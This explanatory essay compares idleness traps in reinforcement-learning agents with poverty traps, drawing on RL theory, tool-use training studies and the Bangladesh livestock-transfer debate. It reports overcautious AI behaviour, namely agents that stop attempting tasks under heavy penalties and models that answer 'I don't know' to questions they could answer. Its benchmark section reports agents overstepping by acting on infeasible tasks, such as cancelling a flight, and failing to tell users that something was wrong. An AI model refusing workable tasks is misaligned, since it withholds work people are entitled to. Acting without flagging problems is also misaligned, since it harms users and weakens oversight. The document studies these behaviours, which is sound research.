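Waits can be much longer when decisions depend on one another. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, built a chain of situations in which the number of updates needed to learn each situation is at least roughly the number needed two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If one situation takes 1,000 updates, the situations two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. This happens even though the gradients are exact, no situation has more than three actions and the agent starts by choosing among them at random. The agent eventually reaches the best policy, but no real training run would last that long.

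The natural policy gradient method avoids this slowdown when gradients are exact. But real agents learn from samples, and Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) showed in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that the method can then settle on a bad action forever. They explained the difference with the committal rate, which is how quickly a method becomes certain of an action if it keeps drawing that action.

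Suppose that idling pays 0.5, trying pays 1, and an agent starts with an even chance of each. Under natural policy gradient with a learning rate of 1, if the agent keeps idling, each idle draw soon cuts the probability of trying by about 40%. Over an endless run of idling, these probabilities add up to a finite total, which leaves about a 24% chance that the agent never tries. Under ordinary policy gradient, the probability of trying after n idle draws falls only about as fast as 1/n. The sum of these probabilities grows without limit, so the agent is certain to try eventually.

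Mei and colleagues proved that a method with no information beyond its own samples can be certain of reaching the best policy only if its shortfall in reward shrinks no faster than 1/t, where t is the number of updates. A faster method therefore risks never reaching that policy. People often interpret PPO, a widely used training method, as a form of natural policy gradient, which is one of these faster methods, so the guarantee that idleness will end does not automatically carry over to PPO.

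### Plateaus before mastery

An agent can also earn almost nothing for a long time while trying constantly. This is common when a task has many steps and the agent is rewarded only for a correct final answer. If each step succeeds half the time, a 20-step task succeeds about once in a million attempts. The task's success rate rises to about one in 1,250 at 70% per step, 12% at 90%, and 82% at 99%. Steady improvement on the individual steps can therefore look like a long period of failure followed by sudden success.

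In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed this process in a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The model could already perform single steps but had to learn to combine them. Beyond a critical task length, the initial training signal was exponentially weak. Mixing easy and hard tasks overcame this, and they proved that the time needed then grows only polynomially.

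Training on the mixture progresses more smoothly when the gaps between task lengths are small. An agent that completes half of its 5-step tasks will, with the same accuracy per step, complete a quarter of 10-step tasks but only one in 256 40-step tasks. It therefore gets a useful signal from 10-step tasks while it is still improving on the 5-step ones. If the next length is 40 instead, the signal from the 5-step tasks fades before the longer tasks provide much, and the agent plateaus for a long time before improving rapidly.

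In experiments on multiplication, Huang and colleagues saw steady progress when the number of digits increased gradually. When the gaps between digit counts were large, performance on the harder problems stayed flat for long periods, and on some it never improved before training ended. The theory gives a reason to expect a plateau to end, but it assumes that the agent keeps trying. An agent that could get more reward by idling might stop trying during the plateau. Worked demonstrations can avoid the plateau because they give feedback on every step.

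### Measuring the wait

A researcher can ask how long an agent or household will take to escape a trap, rather than whether it is trapped. Mengesha, Brouw and colleagues (2026) did this in *Poverty traps are rare, but trappedness isn't*, using about twenty years of survey data on households in 27 European countries. They grouped households by income, health and education, and estimated the chance of moving from each group to every other in a year. This model, a Markov chain, assumes that a household's next move depends only on its present group. From the yearly chances, they calculated the average time before a household leaves the lowest group. In the Netherlands, it was 3.16 years before the COVID-19 pandemic and 3.63 years during it.

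Escape times differed by up to a factor of four between countries with almost the same share of people at risk of poverty or social exclusion, such as Portugal and Latvia. This can happen if, for example, 40% of poor households in one country escape each year and 10% of the others become poor, while in another country the figures are 10% and 2.5%. Both countries would have a steady poverty rate of 20%, but the average spell of poverty would last two and a half years in the first and ten years in the second.

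Escape may also depend on more than income. Mengesha and colleagues used their estimates for 28 countries to predict what would happen if the worst-off households moved up to the 25th percentile in income, in health or in both. In most countries, improving both reduced the predicted risk of returning to poverty within five years by more than the two separate reductions combined. In Denmark and Estonia, raising income alone made almost no difference. These are predictions from survey data, not results of actual aid, and people in poor health may differ from others in ways the surveys missed.

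Mengesha and colleagues argue that measuring escape times makes the yes-or-no question about traps unnecessary. But their method can't rule out a permanent trap, because they add a small chance of moving between every pair of groups to make the calculations work. This guarantees a finite escape time whatever the data contain. They also acknowledge that they can't distinguish a self-reinforcing trap from slow movement.

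An average escape rate can also make poverty look shorter than it is. Suppose that half of a newly poor group has a 50% chance of escaping each year and the other half has a 2% chance. In the first year 26% escape, which suggests an average wait of less than four years. The true average is 26 years, because the slower half waits 50 years on average.

### When the wait is too long

One objection is that a slow escape doesn't help an agent whose training ends first, or a person who dies poor. With D = 0.2, an agent with an attempt rate of 0.01% would raise it to only about 0.0125% after 10,000 time units. If that were the whole training budget, the trap would be effectively permanent. Li and colleagues' chain is a more extreme example, and Kraay and McKenzie agree that people escaping slowly can still benefit from aid.

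The distinction still matters for deciding how to help. In a transient trap, even a small push helps the agent escape sooner. Raising the same agent's attempt rate to 0.1% would cut its wait from about 50,000 units to about 5,000, well within the budget. In a self-reinforcing trap, the effect of such a small push would fade. A trainer can get some idea of which case applies by making the agent try many times and comparing its average reward with that of idling. If trying already earns more, the agent has no skill threshold to cross and only needs to try more often.

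A long wait can turn a temporary trap into a lasting one. The proofs of eventual escape don't account for forgetting. If forgetting lowers an agent's success rate below the break-even rate during the wait, its attempt rate starts to fall again.

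## The case that the agent is right to stay idle

Both explanations so far assume that trying would be worthwhile if the agent or household had more skill, wealth or time. A third explanation, the fundamentals view, drops that assumption. On this view, people and agents put little effort into a task because the task isn't worth it, given their abilities and the payoffs they face.

In one version of the view, the skill yields less than the alternative even when fully learned. The agent with a ceiling of 0.45 in the earlier example is in this position, and so is a household that could earn 100 a year from casual labour but only 90 from running a business. If someone gave that household a business, it would do better to sell it and go back to labouring.

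In the other version, the skill could be worth learning, but the rules reward idling too much. This version is more hopeful because whoever sets the rules can change them.

### When work replaces a benefit

Suppose an unemployed person receives a benefit of 100 a week and can take a job that pays 120. If the government cuts the benefit by 1 for every 1 earned, the person loses the whole benefit and gains only 20 by working. If bus fares and child care cost 25, taking the job leaves the person 5 worse off. Economists call this a welfare trap, or an unemployment trap when the benefit is unemployment pay.

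A one-time gift of 1,000 wouldn't change the comparison, because the person would still lose 5 a week by working. But if the government withdrew only half a unit of benefit for each unit earned, the person would keep 40 of the benefit and have 160 in total. The job would then add 60, or 35 after costs.

OpenStax's *The Poverty Trap*, part of an economics textbook, gives an American example. A single mother of two can earn $8 an hour, and the government guarantees her family $18,000 a year. If she works 2,000 hours, she earns $16,000 and the government adds $2,000, so the family has the same $18,000 it would have had if she hadn't worked. If the government instead withdraws 50 cents of support for each dollar she earns, the same hours bring the family's income to $26,000. However, the government pays the family $10,000 instead of $2,000, and some people who would otherwise have worked full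 time may cut their hours because they can now afford to.

The household has only one equilibrium and returns to it after any gift, so this isn't a poverty trap by Bandiera and colleagues' definition, although the textbook calls it one. It could become one. OpenStax points out that people who don't work miss out on experience and contacts, which makes them less likely to work later. If years without work reduced the unemployed person's potential wage from 120 to below 50, work would no longer be worthwhile after costs, even under the gentler rule. The person would then need training as well as better rules.

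### Penalties that make inaction the best policy

The trainer of a learning agent can make a similar mistake by penalising its actions too heavily. *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, an article from the experiment-tracking company Weights & Biases, describes agents that had to remove patterns from a simulated grid of living cells. The trainers penalised side effects, such as disturbing other patterns. The size of the penalty made little difference below about 0.35. Above that, performance dropped quickly and side effects soon fell to near zero, because the agents had stopped attempting the task. No penalty size produced agents that did the task well with few side effects.

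In a harder task, the agents had to build patterns without disrupting the ones around them. In the overall score, one unit of side effects cancelled out 2.7 units of reward. Every trained agent scored worse than one that never acted. With the skills they had, these agents would have been right to stay idle, although a better training method might have produced an agent that could do the job safely.

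Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call this kind of collapse the inaction trap. They trained a language model to prove theorems one step at a time, with a program checking each step. When they charged the model for every faulty step and gave no reward for a finished proof, its success rate fell to about zero in all three runs. If a failure costs λ points and a success earns nothing, an attempt that succeeds with probability q is worth

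$$-\lambda\,(1-q),$$

which is never more than zero. Even a perfect prover would only break even, so neither practice nor a push could make trying pay. When Li and Shi instead rewarded valid steps or progress and charged nothing for faults, the model kept proving theorems in every run. Combining the penalty with a reward for progress worked in only one run out of three.

A poorly chosen rule can have the same effect. On simulated airline customer-service tasks, Li and Shi found that general rules, such as confirming before acting, soon led the agent to avoid risky actions altogether. Rules based on what the task required, which they phased out early in training, did not. They recommend keeping the reward for success and penalising only specific harmful actions. When they did this with a small model working at a command line, harmful actions fell from 3.7 to 0.7 per episode and productive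 ones rose from about 4 to about 13. But the model completed only about a tenth of its tasks with or without the penalty, so this result is weak evidence of how a penalty would affect a more capable agent.

### Early losses and later gains

Governments face a similar decision when a new industry asks for protection from foreign competitors. The industry loses money now but may become competitive with practice. Economists judge such cases by the Mill-Bastable test. John Stuart Mill required that the industry eventually survive without protection. Charles Bastable added that its later gains must repay the early losses, with gains counting for less the later they arrive.

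Suppose an agent that tries loses 0.2 points a step for the 20 steps it spends learning, then gains 0.4 a step. This meets Mill's condition, but whether it meets Bastable's depends on how long the gains last. Over 25 steps, the agent loses 4 points and gains only 2, so trying fails Bastable's condition. The gains equal the losses at 30 steps, and by 100 steps the agent has gained 32 points against the same loss of 4. Discounting can also decide the result. If each step counts for 5% less than the one before, trying still meets Bastable's condition over an endless future, but at 6% it fails however long the gains last.

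An agent is right to stay idle if trying would fail the test. The agent with a ceiling of 0.45 fails Mill's condition because it never reaches the break-even rate of 0.5. If the forgetful agent with a ceiling of 0.9 has at least eight attempts ahead of it and the trainer doesn't discount later points heavily, it passes the test, so its idleness is a trap.

The result also depends on whose gains count. A training run might end after 25 steps, while the company that owns the model keeps using it for years. The agent in the example would be right to idle if only the points it earned in training mattered, but wrong if the company's later benefits counted too.

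To justify helping an industry that passes the test, a government also needs a reason to think that private investors won't cover its early losses. They should be willing to if the industry's future profits are predictable. For an agent trained by policy gradient, the reason is that training doesn't credit an attempt with the skill it builds for later.

### A tool that fell out of use

An experiment by Kim and colleagues comes close to testing the fundamentals view. They trained Mini-o3, a visual agent that had already learned to zoom in on parts of an image, on 1,200 questions about three-dimensional scenes, such as which way a person is facing. The agent could zoom in or answer straight away. Zooming makes an answer longer, and counting answers that exceeded the turn limit as failures would have discouraged it, so they excluded those answers. They then tested the agent on 5,250 multiple-choice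 questions and averaged its accuracy over eight answers to each.

Under ordinary training, the agent almost stopped zooming, while its accuracy rose from 54.5% to 59.2%. Kim and colleagues then repeated the training with the zoom tool banned, with a bonus for correct answers that used it, and with an extra reward for varied output whenever the agent's writing became too predictable.

| Training | Runs using the tool at the end | Accuracy |
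|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 2% | 59.2% |
| Tool banned | 0% | 58.1% |
| Bonus for using the tool | 100% | 59.9% |
| Reward for variety | about 3% | 62.9% |
| Reward for variety, tool banned | 0% | 57.8% |

The effect of the bonus supports the fundamentals view. The bonus raised tool use from 2% to 100% but accuracy by only 0.7 points. If the agent had given up a valuable tool, restoring its use should have raised accuracy much more. On a separate set of spatial questions, the bonus lowered accuracy, which was 77.6% before training, 76.7% after ordinary training and 74.5% after training with the bonus. Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern on medical images with a different agent and a wider set of tools. Accuracy was 46.3% with ordinary training, 47.2% with a tool bonus and 48.8% with a reward for variety.

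The 1.1-point gap between ordinary training and the ban counts partly against the view that the agent is right to stay idle. Both agents ended up answering almost entirely without the tool, so they should have been about equally accurate if zooming helped only with the question at hand. The agent that zoomed early on seems to have learned something that it kept after it stopped. Kim and colleagues compare the early zooming to scaffolding that builders remove once the building stands. So although the agent may have been right to stop zooming, it would have been a mistake for it never to zoom at all.

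A gap of 1.1 points is weak evidence by itself, because Kim and colleagues give only one result for each setting and training runs can vary. With the reward for variety, the gap is 5.1 points (62.9% with the tool and 57.8% without it). The benefit seems to come from early practice, since rewarding variety for only the first 60 steps still produced 62.5%. More practice of the same kind was less useful. At step 40, the agent with the tool bonus zoomed about three times as often as the ordinary agent, but its zooms overlapped just as much. The agent with the reward for variety looked at a wider range of places.

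Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tested two models with and without a zoom tool at 21 points during training. Most of the improvement appeared when the tool was unavailable too. Training made the tool less harmful; for example, zooming spoiled fewer correct answers. It did much less to help the models use the tool to correct their mistakes.

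A tool can correct only the answers a model would otherwise get wrong, so it becomes less valuable as the model improves. If a model gets 60% of answers right unaided and a tool corrects a fifth of its mistakes, the tool adds 8 points. Once the model gets 90% right, the same tool adds only 2. An agent can therefore have good reason to drop a tool that was once worth using, just as a household might drop its plans for a business if casual wages rose.

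These findings may not apply to every tool. Su and colleagues reached a contrary result on a different mix of tasks. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) proposes instead that training collapses in agents that use tools over several turns because it assigns credit to the wrong parts of their work. If training penalises a tool for failures that had other causes, an agent may abandon it even though it was worth using.

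### When agents should hold back

An agent can also be right to hold back, however skilled it is, when a task is impossible or would cause harm. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, built 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents recognise such cases. In each pair, one task is feasible and the other differs by a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that disagree. To pass, an agent must go ahead with the first task and openly decline the second or ask for clarification, so an agent that always acts or always refuses passes no pairs.

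The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, each of which matched a feasible task with a counterpart where the model should hold back. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the feasible tasks but held back correctly on only 59.1% of the counterparts. They went ahead in about 22% of the counterpart runs, and in another 18% they avoided the harmful action but didn't tell the user that anything was wrong. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. A model that completed the feasible task was, if anything, slightly less likely to handle its counterpart correctly.

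*HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a different set of 60 pairs. GPT-5.6-Luna passed 48.3% and GPT-6-Astra passed 70.0%, but because the tasks are different, these scores don't measure how much models have improved. Luo and colleagues also revised Luna's harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and controls when it stops. This raised Luna's share of correct refusals from 61.7% to 83.3% and its completion of feasible tasks from 68.3% to 76.7%, so better restraint doesn't have to reduce useful work.

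Trainers can penalize tool use to discourage needless attempts, but Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Act Wisely* that a flat penalty fails at any size. A harsh penalty discourages calls that the agent needs, while a mild one has almost no effect under GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each answer with others to the same question. GRPO divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. If half of the answers are right, a penalty of 0.05 for using a tool changes an answer's score by about 0.1, whereas being right changes it by about 2. But the argument about mild penalties doesn't hold for questions that the agent always gets right. Tool use is then the only source of differences in reward, so after the division even a tiny penalty has as much effect as a large one.

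Yan and colleagues' method scores accuracy and tool use separately, and compares tool use only among correct answers. Their agent used tools 2% of the time, compared with 98% for one trained with standard GRPO, and was more accurate.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, make the charge depend on how hard the question is. Their method, EAPO, generates 16 answers to each question and disables tools for at least two of them, which shows whether the agent can manage without help. It then multiplies the reward for each answer that used tools by

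$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-(c-c_{\min})},$$

where d is the share of the 16 answers that are wrong, c is the number of tool calls in the answer, and c_min is the smallest number of calls in any correct answer. An answer without tools keeps its full reward.

Suppose one correct answer used two calls and another used none. The two-call answer keeps only 24% of its reward if 14 of the 16 answers were correct, but 89% if just two were. If instead every correct answer needed at least two calls, the two-call answer keeps its full reward. The penalty is therefore heavy only when the agent usually succeeds and could have used fewer calls.

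In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, EAPO averaged 2.08 tool calls per knowledge question, compared with 2.87 for GRPO, and its answers matched the correct ones more closely. On one set of these questions, removing the penalty for calls raised the average from 1.99 to 3.49 and made the answers worse. On mathematics, EAPO was more accurate than GRPO (63.5% against 60.2%) but made slightly more calls. Many of EAPO's calls were probably unnecessary. The original model could solve 90.2% of grade-school problems without tools, yet after training with EAPO it still made about one call per problem.

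### What practice could change

An agent's current payoffs don't show what it could earn after practice, so critics of the fundamentals view can fairly object to Chow's rule, which considers only present skill. The objection also applies to EAPO's answers without tools, which show what the agent can do now but not whether it could learn to use the tool better. But the objection doesn't show that practice would be worthwhile. Supporters of any unprofitable industry can claim it is in its infancy, and the Mill-Bastable test requires a forecast of how quickly the industry will learn and how good it will become.

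A trainer can get some idea of an agent's ceiling by making it practise for a while. In the earlier worked example, the agents with ceilings of 0.9 and 0.45 looked identical at a success rate of 0.4, but one step of constant trying would raise the first to 0.50 and the second only to 0.41. Real learning is less regular, and a plateau like those in Huang and colleagues' multiplication experiments could make a capable learner look as if it had a low ceiling.

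Kim and colleagues' tool bonus was a trial of this kind. The agent practised zooming until it did so in every run, but accuracy hardly improved, which suggests that zooming could not help much on those questions. The agent with the reward for variety, however, gained 3.7 points over ordinary training, even though it also stopped zooming. Practice with a tool can therefore improve other skills, and a trainer who measured only whether zooming had become worthwhile would miss that benefit.

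Economists can run a similar trial by giving poor households the means to do better-paid work, as in the livestock gifts that Balboni and colleagues studied in Bangladesh. They estimated that many poor households there were in the wrong jobs, which is evidence that something other than a lack of ability kept those households poor.

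## Whether poor households face a threshold

Once their assets have stopped changing much from year to year, a household stuck below a threshold and a household with low earning power look the same, because both own little. Only a large gain or loss would reveal the difference, and large gains are rare. In the Bangladeshi villages that Balboni and colleagues studied, only 5.9% of the poorest households that received no aid had a gain comparable to the price of a cow.

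A mixture of two types of household can also look like a poverty trap. Suppose that every household keeps half of its wealth and income each year, and that some earn 100 a year and others 400, however wealthy they are. The low earners' wealth settles at 100 and the high earners' at 400, wherever it starts, so no household faces a threshold. But most households with little wealth will be low earners, and most with a lot will be high earners. If 90% of the households at a wealth of 150 are low earners, the group's average falls to 140 the next year. If 90% of those at 350 are high earners, the average rises to 360. An economist who plotted these averages would draw an S-shaped curve with an apparent threshold near 250.

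### Three thousand cows

In 2007 BRAC, a Bangladeshi non-governmental organisation, began giving livestock to extremely poor women in 20 randomly selected areas. Women in another 20 areas had to wait until after 2011. Each woman chose from several bundles worth about 9,045 taka, or $490 at purchasing-power parity (which adjusts for local prices), and 91% chose a cow. BRAC also trained the women and helped with their living costs for the first 40 weeks. Balboni and colleagues followed some 6,000 poor households in all 40 areas from 2007 to 2018.

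Before the transfers, the value of villagers' productive assets, such as land, animals and tools, clustered around 280 taka and 650,000 taka, with hardly any households in between. Receiving cows moved more than 3,000 households from the lower cluster into the gap, where any unstable threshold should be.

Balboni and colleagues then plotted each household's assets in 2011 against its assets in 2007, including the cow. The curve was S-shaped and crossed the 45-degree line from below at 9,309 taka ($504). On the logarithmic scale they used, households that started below this threshold lost an average of 14% of their assets in four years, while those above it gained 16%. The threshold is about 300 taka more than the price of a typical cow, and that difference is roughly what a cart or a livestock shed costs. The researchers' preferred explanation is that a cow is profitable only if its owner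 also has such assets, for example a cart to take milk to a distant market. A woman without a cart can't rent one for a day or borrow to buy one.

Over the 11 years from just after the transfer to 2018, the gap in productive assets between households above and below the threshold widened by about 10,700 taka, and the gap in yearly consumption widened by about 3,500 taka. Two years after the transfer, however, yearly consumption above the threshold had fallen by about 2,300 taka relative to consumption below it, as one would expect if the households above the threshold were investing first.

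However, the threshold did not separate households cleanly. In 2018, almost half of the younger women who had started above it still had assets worth at least the transfer, but so did 30% of those who had started below it. If every household had faced the same threshold and luck had played no part, these figures would have been close to 100% and 0%.

Balboni and colleagues also estimated how many women were in the wrong occupation. They inferred each woman's skill with livestock, and her dislike of each kind of work, from the hours she worked before the transfer and two years after it. They calculated what she would do if she owned as much as richer villagers typically did, about 43,700 taka excluding land. With that much, 90% would have done best to work only with livestock and 2% to work only for wages, yet almost all the women relied entirely on wage labour at the start. They estimated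 that 97% were in the wrong occupation (96% in their detailed results, which cover the 65% of women whose skills they could estimate).

If the model is right about how the women would manage with far more animals, this is strong evidence that they do not lack ability. It is weaker evidence of a threshold, because the calculation gives each woman the equivalent of nearly five cows, and a household slowly saving towards five cows without facing any threshold would also count as being in the wrong occupation.

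### Three checks on the threshold

BRAC chose areas at random, but the small differences in wealth that put one recipient above the threshold and another below it were not random. A woman who already owned a cart might also have been healthier, more skilled or better connected. Balboni and colleagues checked in three ways whether such differences explained their result.

They first looked at the villages that had to wait for the programme. There the curve crossed the 45-degree line only once, from above, and households with more assets tended to lose some of them. Households that a cow would have lifted over the threshold did no better than the rest. So slightly richer households would probably not have pulled ahead without the programme. But the waiting households had received neither cows nor training, so this comparison can't show whether slightly richer women made better use of that help.

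The second check adjusted for age, health, schooling, literacy, numeracy and mental wellbeing, and the S-shape remained. This rules out the measured traits as the explanation. Those traits may be weak indicators of talent with animals, though, in a group where only 7% could read and the average woman had about half a year of schooling.

For their third check, Balboni and colleagues estimated separate thresholds for groups that differed in local livestock earnings, saving, education or anxiety, because a household that earns or saves more should be able to escape from a lower starting point. Two households with the same initial assets could then be on opposite sides of their own thresholds. Households still gained if they were above their own threshold and lost if they were below it. However, a household that earns or saves more should gain more even if nobody is trapped. Balboni and colleagues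 partly answer this objection by showing that, for households that should face the high threshold, being above the low one made no difference.

The third check also left one difference between the households it compared. They had owned the same amount before the transfer, but the cows they received varied in recorded value.

### Rich households or expensive cows

Karlan, Raswan and Udry (2026), in *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the apparent threshold mainly reflected where people lived. Balboni and colleagues had valued each cow at the median price in its area. In 12 of the 20 areas that price was at least 10,000 taka, so every recipient there counted as above the threshold, even if she had owned nothing. Of the 1,549 households that had reported no assets, 769 were placed above the threshold and 780 below it solely because of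 the local price. Carts and sheds can't explain that split, because none of these households had reported owning any.

Areas with expensive cows also tended to have less river erosion, more electricity and better-educated household heads. When Karlan and colleagues analysed cheap-cow and expensive-cow areas separately, the curve no longer steepened near the threshold in either. In a regression that included both the threshold and the type of area, being above the threshold was associated with 359 taka of extra growth in the value of cows by 2018, down from 2,239. Living in an expensive-cow area was associated with 2,274 taka of extra growth.

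The separate analyses are less decisive than they look. In the expensive-cow areas everyone started above the threshold, so data from those areas could not have revealed it. In the cheap-cow areas only about a fifth started above it. Expensive cows may also have been better cows, in which case women in those areas really did receive a bigger push. But better cows can't be the whole explanation, because Karlan and colleagues found that poor households in expensive-cow areas accumulated assets faster even when BRAC had given them nothing.

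The long-run gap in assets was also fragile. Three households that started just above the threshold reported going from no land to land worth between 2 and 5 million taka. Excluding them reduces the extra growth in land value from about 9,800 taka to 3,500, which is no longer statistically significant. The gap in consumption hardly changes, so these three households don't account for the whole divergence.

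### How to count a household with nothing

The crossing at 9,309 taka also depends on how economists treat households that report no assets, as 8.4% did in 2011. Zero has no logarithm, so Balboni and colleagues converted assets of x taka to

$$\ln\!\left(\frac{x}{1000}+1\right).$$

Suppose ten households each own 10,000 taka, and nine increase their wealth to 13,000 while the tenth loses everything. Their average wealth rises by 17%. On this scale, though, the average falls slightly, because each gain counts as 0.24 and the loss as 2.4. The average would rise if the formula divided by 10,000 instead of 1,000, and would fall steeply if it divided by 1.

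The real data show the same pattern. When Karlan and colleagues plotted assets in taka instead of logarithms, the curve was above the 45-degree line everywhere, so households gained on average wherever they started. The curve also no longer crossed the line when assets were divided by 100 or by 10,000. The two clusters in the villages' assets, which had seemed to confirm the threshold, appear only on a logarithmic scale.

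In a reply in May 2026, Balboni and colleagues agreed that the position of the curve depends on whether it is drawn in taka or in logarithms. They argued that a curve in taka describes a household of average productivity, while a curve in logarithms describes the median household, which outliers affect less. The logarithmic curve describes the median only if productivity is symmetrically distributed on a logarithmic scale. When Karlan and colleagues estimated medians directly, households on both sides of the threshold gained, although those above it gained more. Balboni and colleagues could restore the crossing by assuming that every household owned at least the cheapest asset found among its poor neighbours. Karlan and colleagues had tried adding 100 taka to every household's assets and found no crossing.

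Balboni and colleagues also conceded a larger point in their reply, that an S-shaped curve neither proves nor rules out a trap if households or villages differ in unmeasured ways. They now rest their case on the long-run comparison between areas that received cows early and areas that had to wait. They conclude that at least some households were trapped, but can't say which ones.

That comparison is good evidence that the programme worked, but the training alone might have produced a lasting benefit. A better test for a threshold is to give similar households different amounts. *Big Push Asset Transfer* describes a trial of this kind with 3,469 poor households in southern Egypt, some of which received a half-size transfer. The trial found no sign of a trap on average, whatever households owned at the start. A minority could still be trapped without this showing in the average, and both transfer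 sizes might have left households on the same side of a threshold.

### Herders and everyone else

Bangladesh is the most closely studied case, but economists have looked for thresholds in many other places. Karlan and colleagues examined seven similar programmes, in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan, Peru and another part of Bangladesh. They found no curve that convincingly crossed the 45-degree line from below, but they don't take this as evidence against traps, because the data were noisy and the transfers may not have brought people near a threshold.

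Earlier studies followed households without giving them anything. According to Bandiera and colleagues, Jalan and Ravallion (2004) and Lokshin and Ravallion (2004) fitted flexible curves to household income and consumption in rural China, Russia and Hungary. The curves bent, but not enough to create a second resting point. Poor households took longer than rich ones to recover from a setback, however. Naschold (2013) also found no second resting point using an index of household assets in Ethiopia and Pakistan.

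Arunachalam and Shenoy (2017) designed a test that doesn't require drawing the curve. If all households have the same resting point, those that look richest this year have mostly been lucky, so they are the most likely to lose wealth or income next year. If there is a threshold, the chance of a loss should drop sharply just above it. They looked for such a drop among 7,500 rural Indian households over about 30 years and found none. Instead, upper-caste households settled at a level about three times as high as disadvantaged-caste households did. Many poor families therefore stayed poor, but a one-off gift would not have changed where they settled.

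The test counts only whether a household gained or lost wealth, so the choice of scale doesn't matter. But a strong enough mixture of household types can still make the results falsely suggest a threshold. In the example of low and high earners, 90% of households at 150 lose wealth and only 10% of those at 350 do, although nobody is trapped. In the Bangladesh data, the result depends on how researchers group the households. Karlan and colleagues found signs of a threshold in both cheap-cow and expensive-cow areas when they formed ten groups of equal size, but found none in either area when they used groups covering equal ranges of wealth.

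The clearest signs of thresholds come from herders. In *Stochastic wealth dynamics and risk management among a poor population*, Lybbert, Barrett and colleagues (2004) used the herd histories of 55 households in southern Ethiopia over 17 years. They found that herds tended to settle at one of several sizes, with a threshold at 15 to 20 cattle, the smallest herd that can make the seasonal journey to better pasture. Rainfall and other shocks moved families from one stable herd size to another, which provided the observations near the threshold that most surveys lack. The sample was small, and better herders may have owned the larger herds.

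Herders also behave as if the threshold were real. Santos and Barrett (2011) found that Ethiopian herders make informal loans to neighbours close to the threshold, but not to those with far fewer cattle. In northern Kenya, Janzen and Carter (2019) randomly offered discounts on livestock insurance and estimated a threshold equivalent to about 10 to 15 cattle. In bad times, families above it sold animals to keep eating normally, while families below it ate less to keep their animals. Barrett and Carter (2013), in *The Economics of Poverty Traps and Persistent Poverty*, recommend looking for behaviour like this, which makes sense only if there is a trap, instead of estimating the curve.

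Indivisible assets and missing credit explain much of the contrast. Herders without loans or other work can't build up gradually to a herd large enough to travel, whereas people in most places can take intermediate steps. Even in the Bangladeshi villages, people could buy a chicken for about 100 taka or a goat for about 1,000. For a trap to exist there, one cow must be more profitable than several smaller animals of the same total value. Karlan and colleagues know of no study that has measured the returns on everything a poor household could invest in.

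The explanation doesn't fit every case. Adato, Carter and May (2006) found an S-shaped curve for household assets in South Africa, where people had more ways to earn a living than the herders did. Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement, because herds are easier to measure than income, which varies from year to year and may include help from neighbours.

David McKenzie, who had earlier reviewed the evidence on poverty traps with Aart Kraay, questions how much a livestock threshold would explain even if it were real. In the World Bank's *The dangers of taking theory too literally, of log(x/a+1) transforms*, he notes that the two stable asset levels in Bangladesh were about $410 and $800, so the households that escaped were still very poor. In his view, little schooling and living in the wrong place held the women back far more than not having a cow.

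The evidence best fits a mixed answer, in which a threshold traps some poor households but not others. Jee, in *Traps and Transfers*, combined data from 27 randomised trials covering 75,000 households, and allowed for differences in ability and for people who save in order to escape. About 60% of the trials showed signs of a trap, but on average only 25% of the households in a trial were trapped. Many more were below the threshold, but some of these could save their way past it and others would have stayed poor even with a gift. These shares depend on Jee's model of how households earn and save, but they would explain why a curve averaged over a whole population so often shows no sign of a trap.

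### Starting identical copies at different levels

Most of these difficulties arise because households differ. Balboni and colleagues point out in their reply that if all households were identical, the curve would be S-shaped if and only if there were a trap. A trainer can come close to this condition by training copies of one model, starting at different skill levels.

The three agents in the earlier worked example behaved alike at a success rate of 0.40, but they would be easy to tell apart. The table shows each agent's success rate after ten steps from two starting points.

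| Version | Started at 0.40 | Started at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting, ceiling 0.9 (self-reinforcing trap) | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No forgetting, ceiling 0.9 (transient trap) | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Forgetting, ceiling 0.45 (justified idleness) | 0.22 | 0.32 |

If one copy falls and the other rises, this indicates a threshold between their starting points. If both rise, the agent needs only time. If both fall, the threshold may be above both starting points, so the trainer should try higher ones before concluding that the agent is right to stay idle.

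Real training runs involve luck, so the trainer should run several copies of the agent from each starting point. The trainer should also measure skill by making every copy attempt the task, because an agent that has stopped trying would otherwise provide almost no data.

The copies should differ only in skill, but this is hard to arrange because worked demonstrations would make a copy more skilled and probably also make it try more often. If that copy then did better than the others, its higher attempt rate might be the reason, much as the price of cows may have mattered more in Bangladesh than what a household owned. To separate the two effects, the trainer could start some copies with the same skill but different attempt rates, and others with different skill but the same attempt rate.

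## How penalties for errors train a model to stop answering

Che and colleagues proved that a model that loses points for wrong answers may learn to reply "I don't know" to almost every question, including ones it would nearly always get right, when it should decline only those it can't handle. They then produced this behavior in two language models. The model is in a do-nothing equilibrium because it has stopped answering questions that it still has the skill to answer.

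### Why trainers penalise wrong answers

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing can only help. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examines ten popular tests, nine of which give no credit for admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, yet it scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors.

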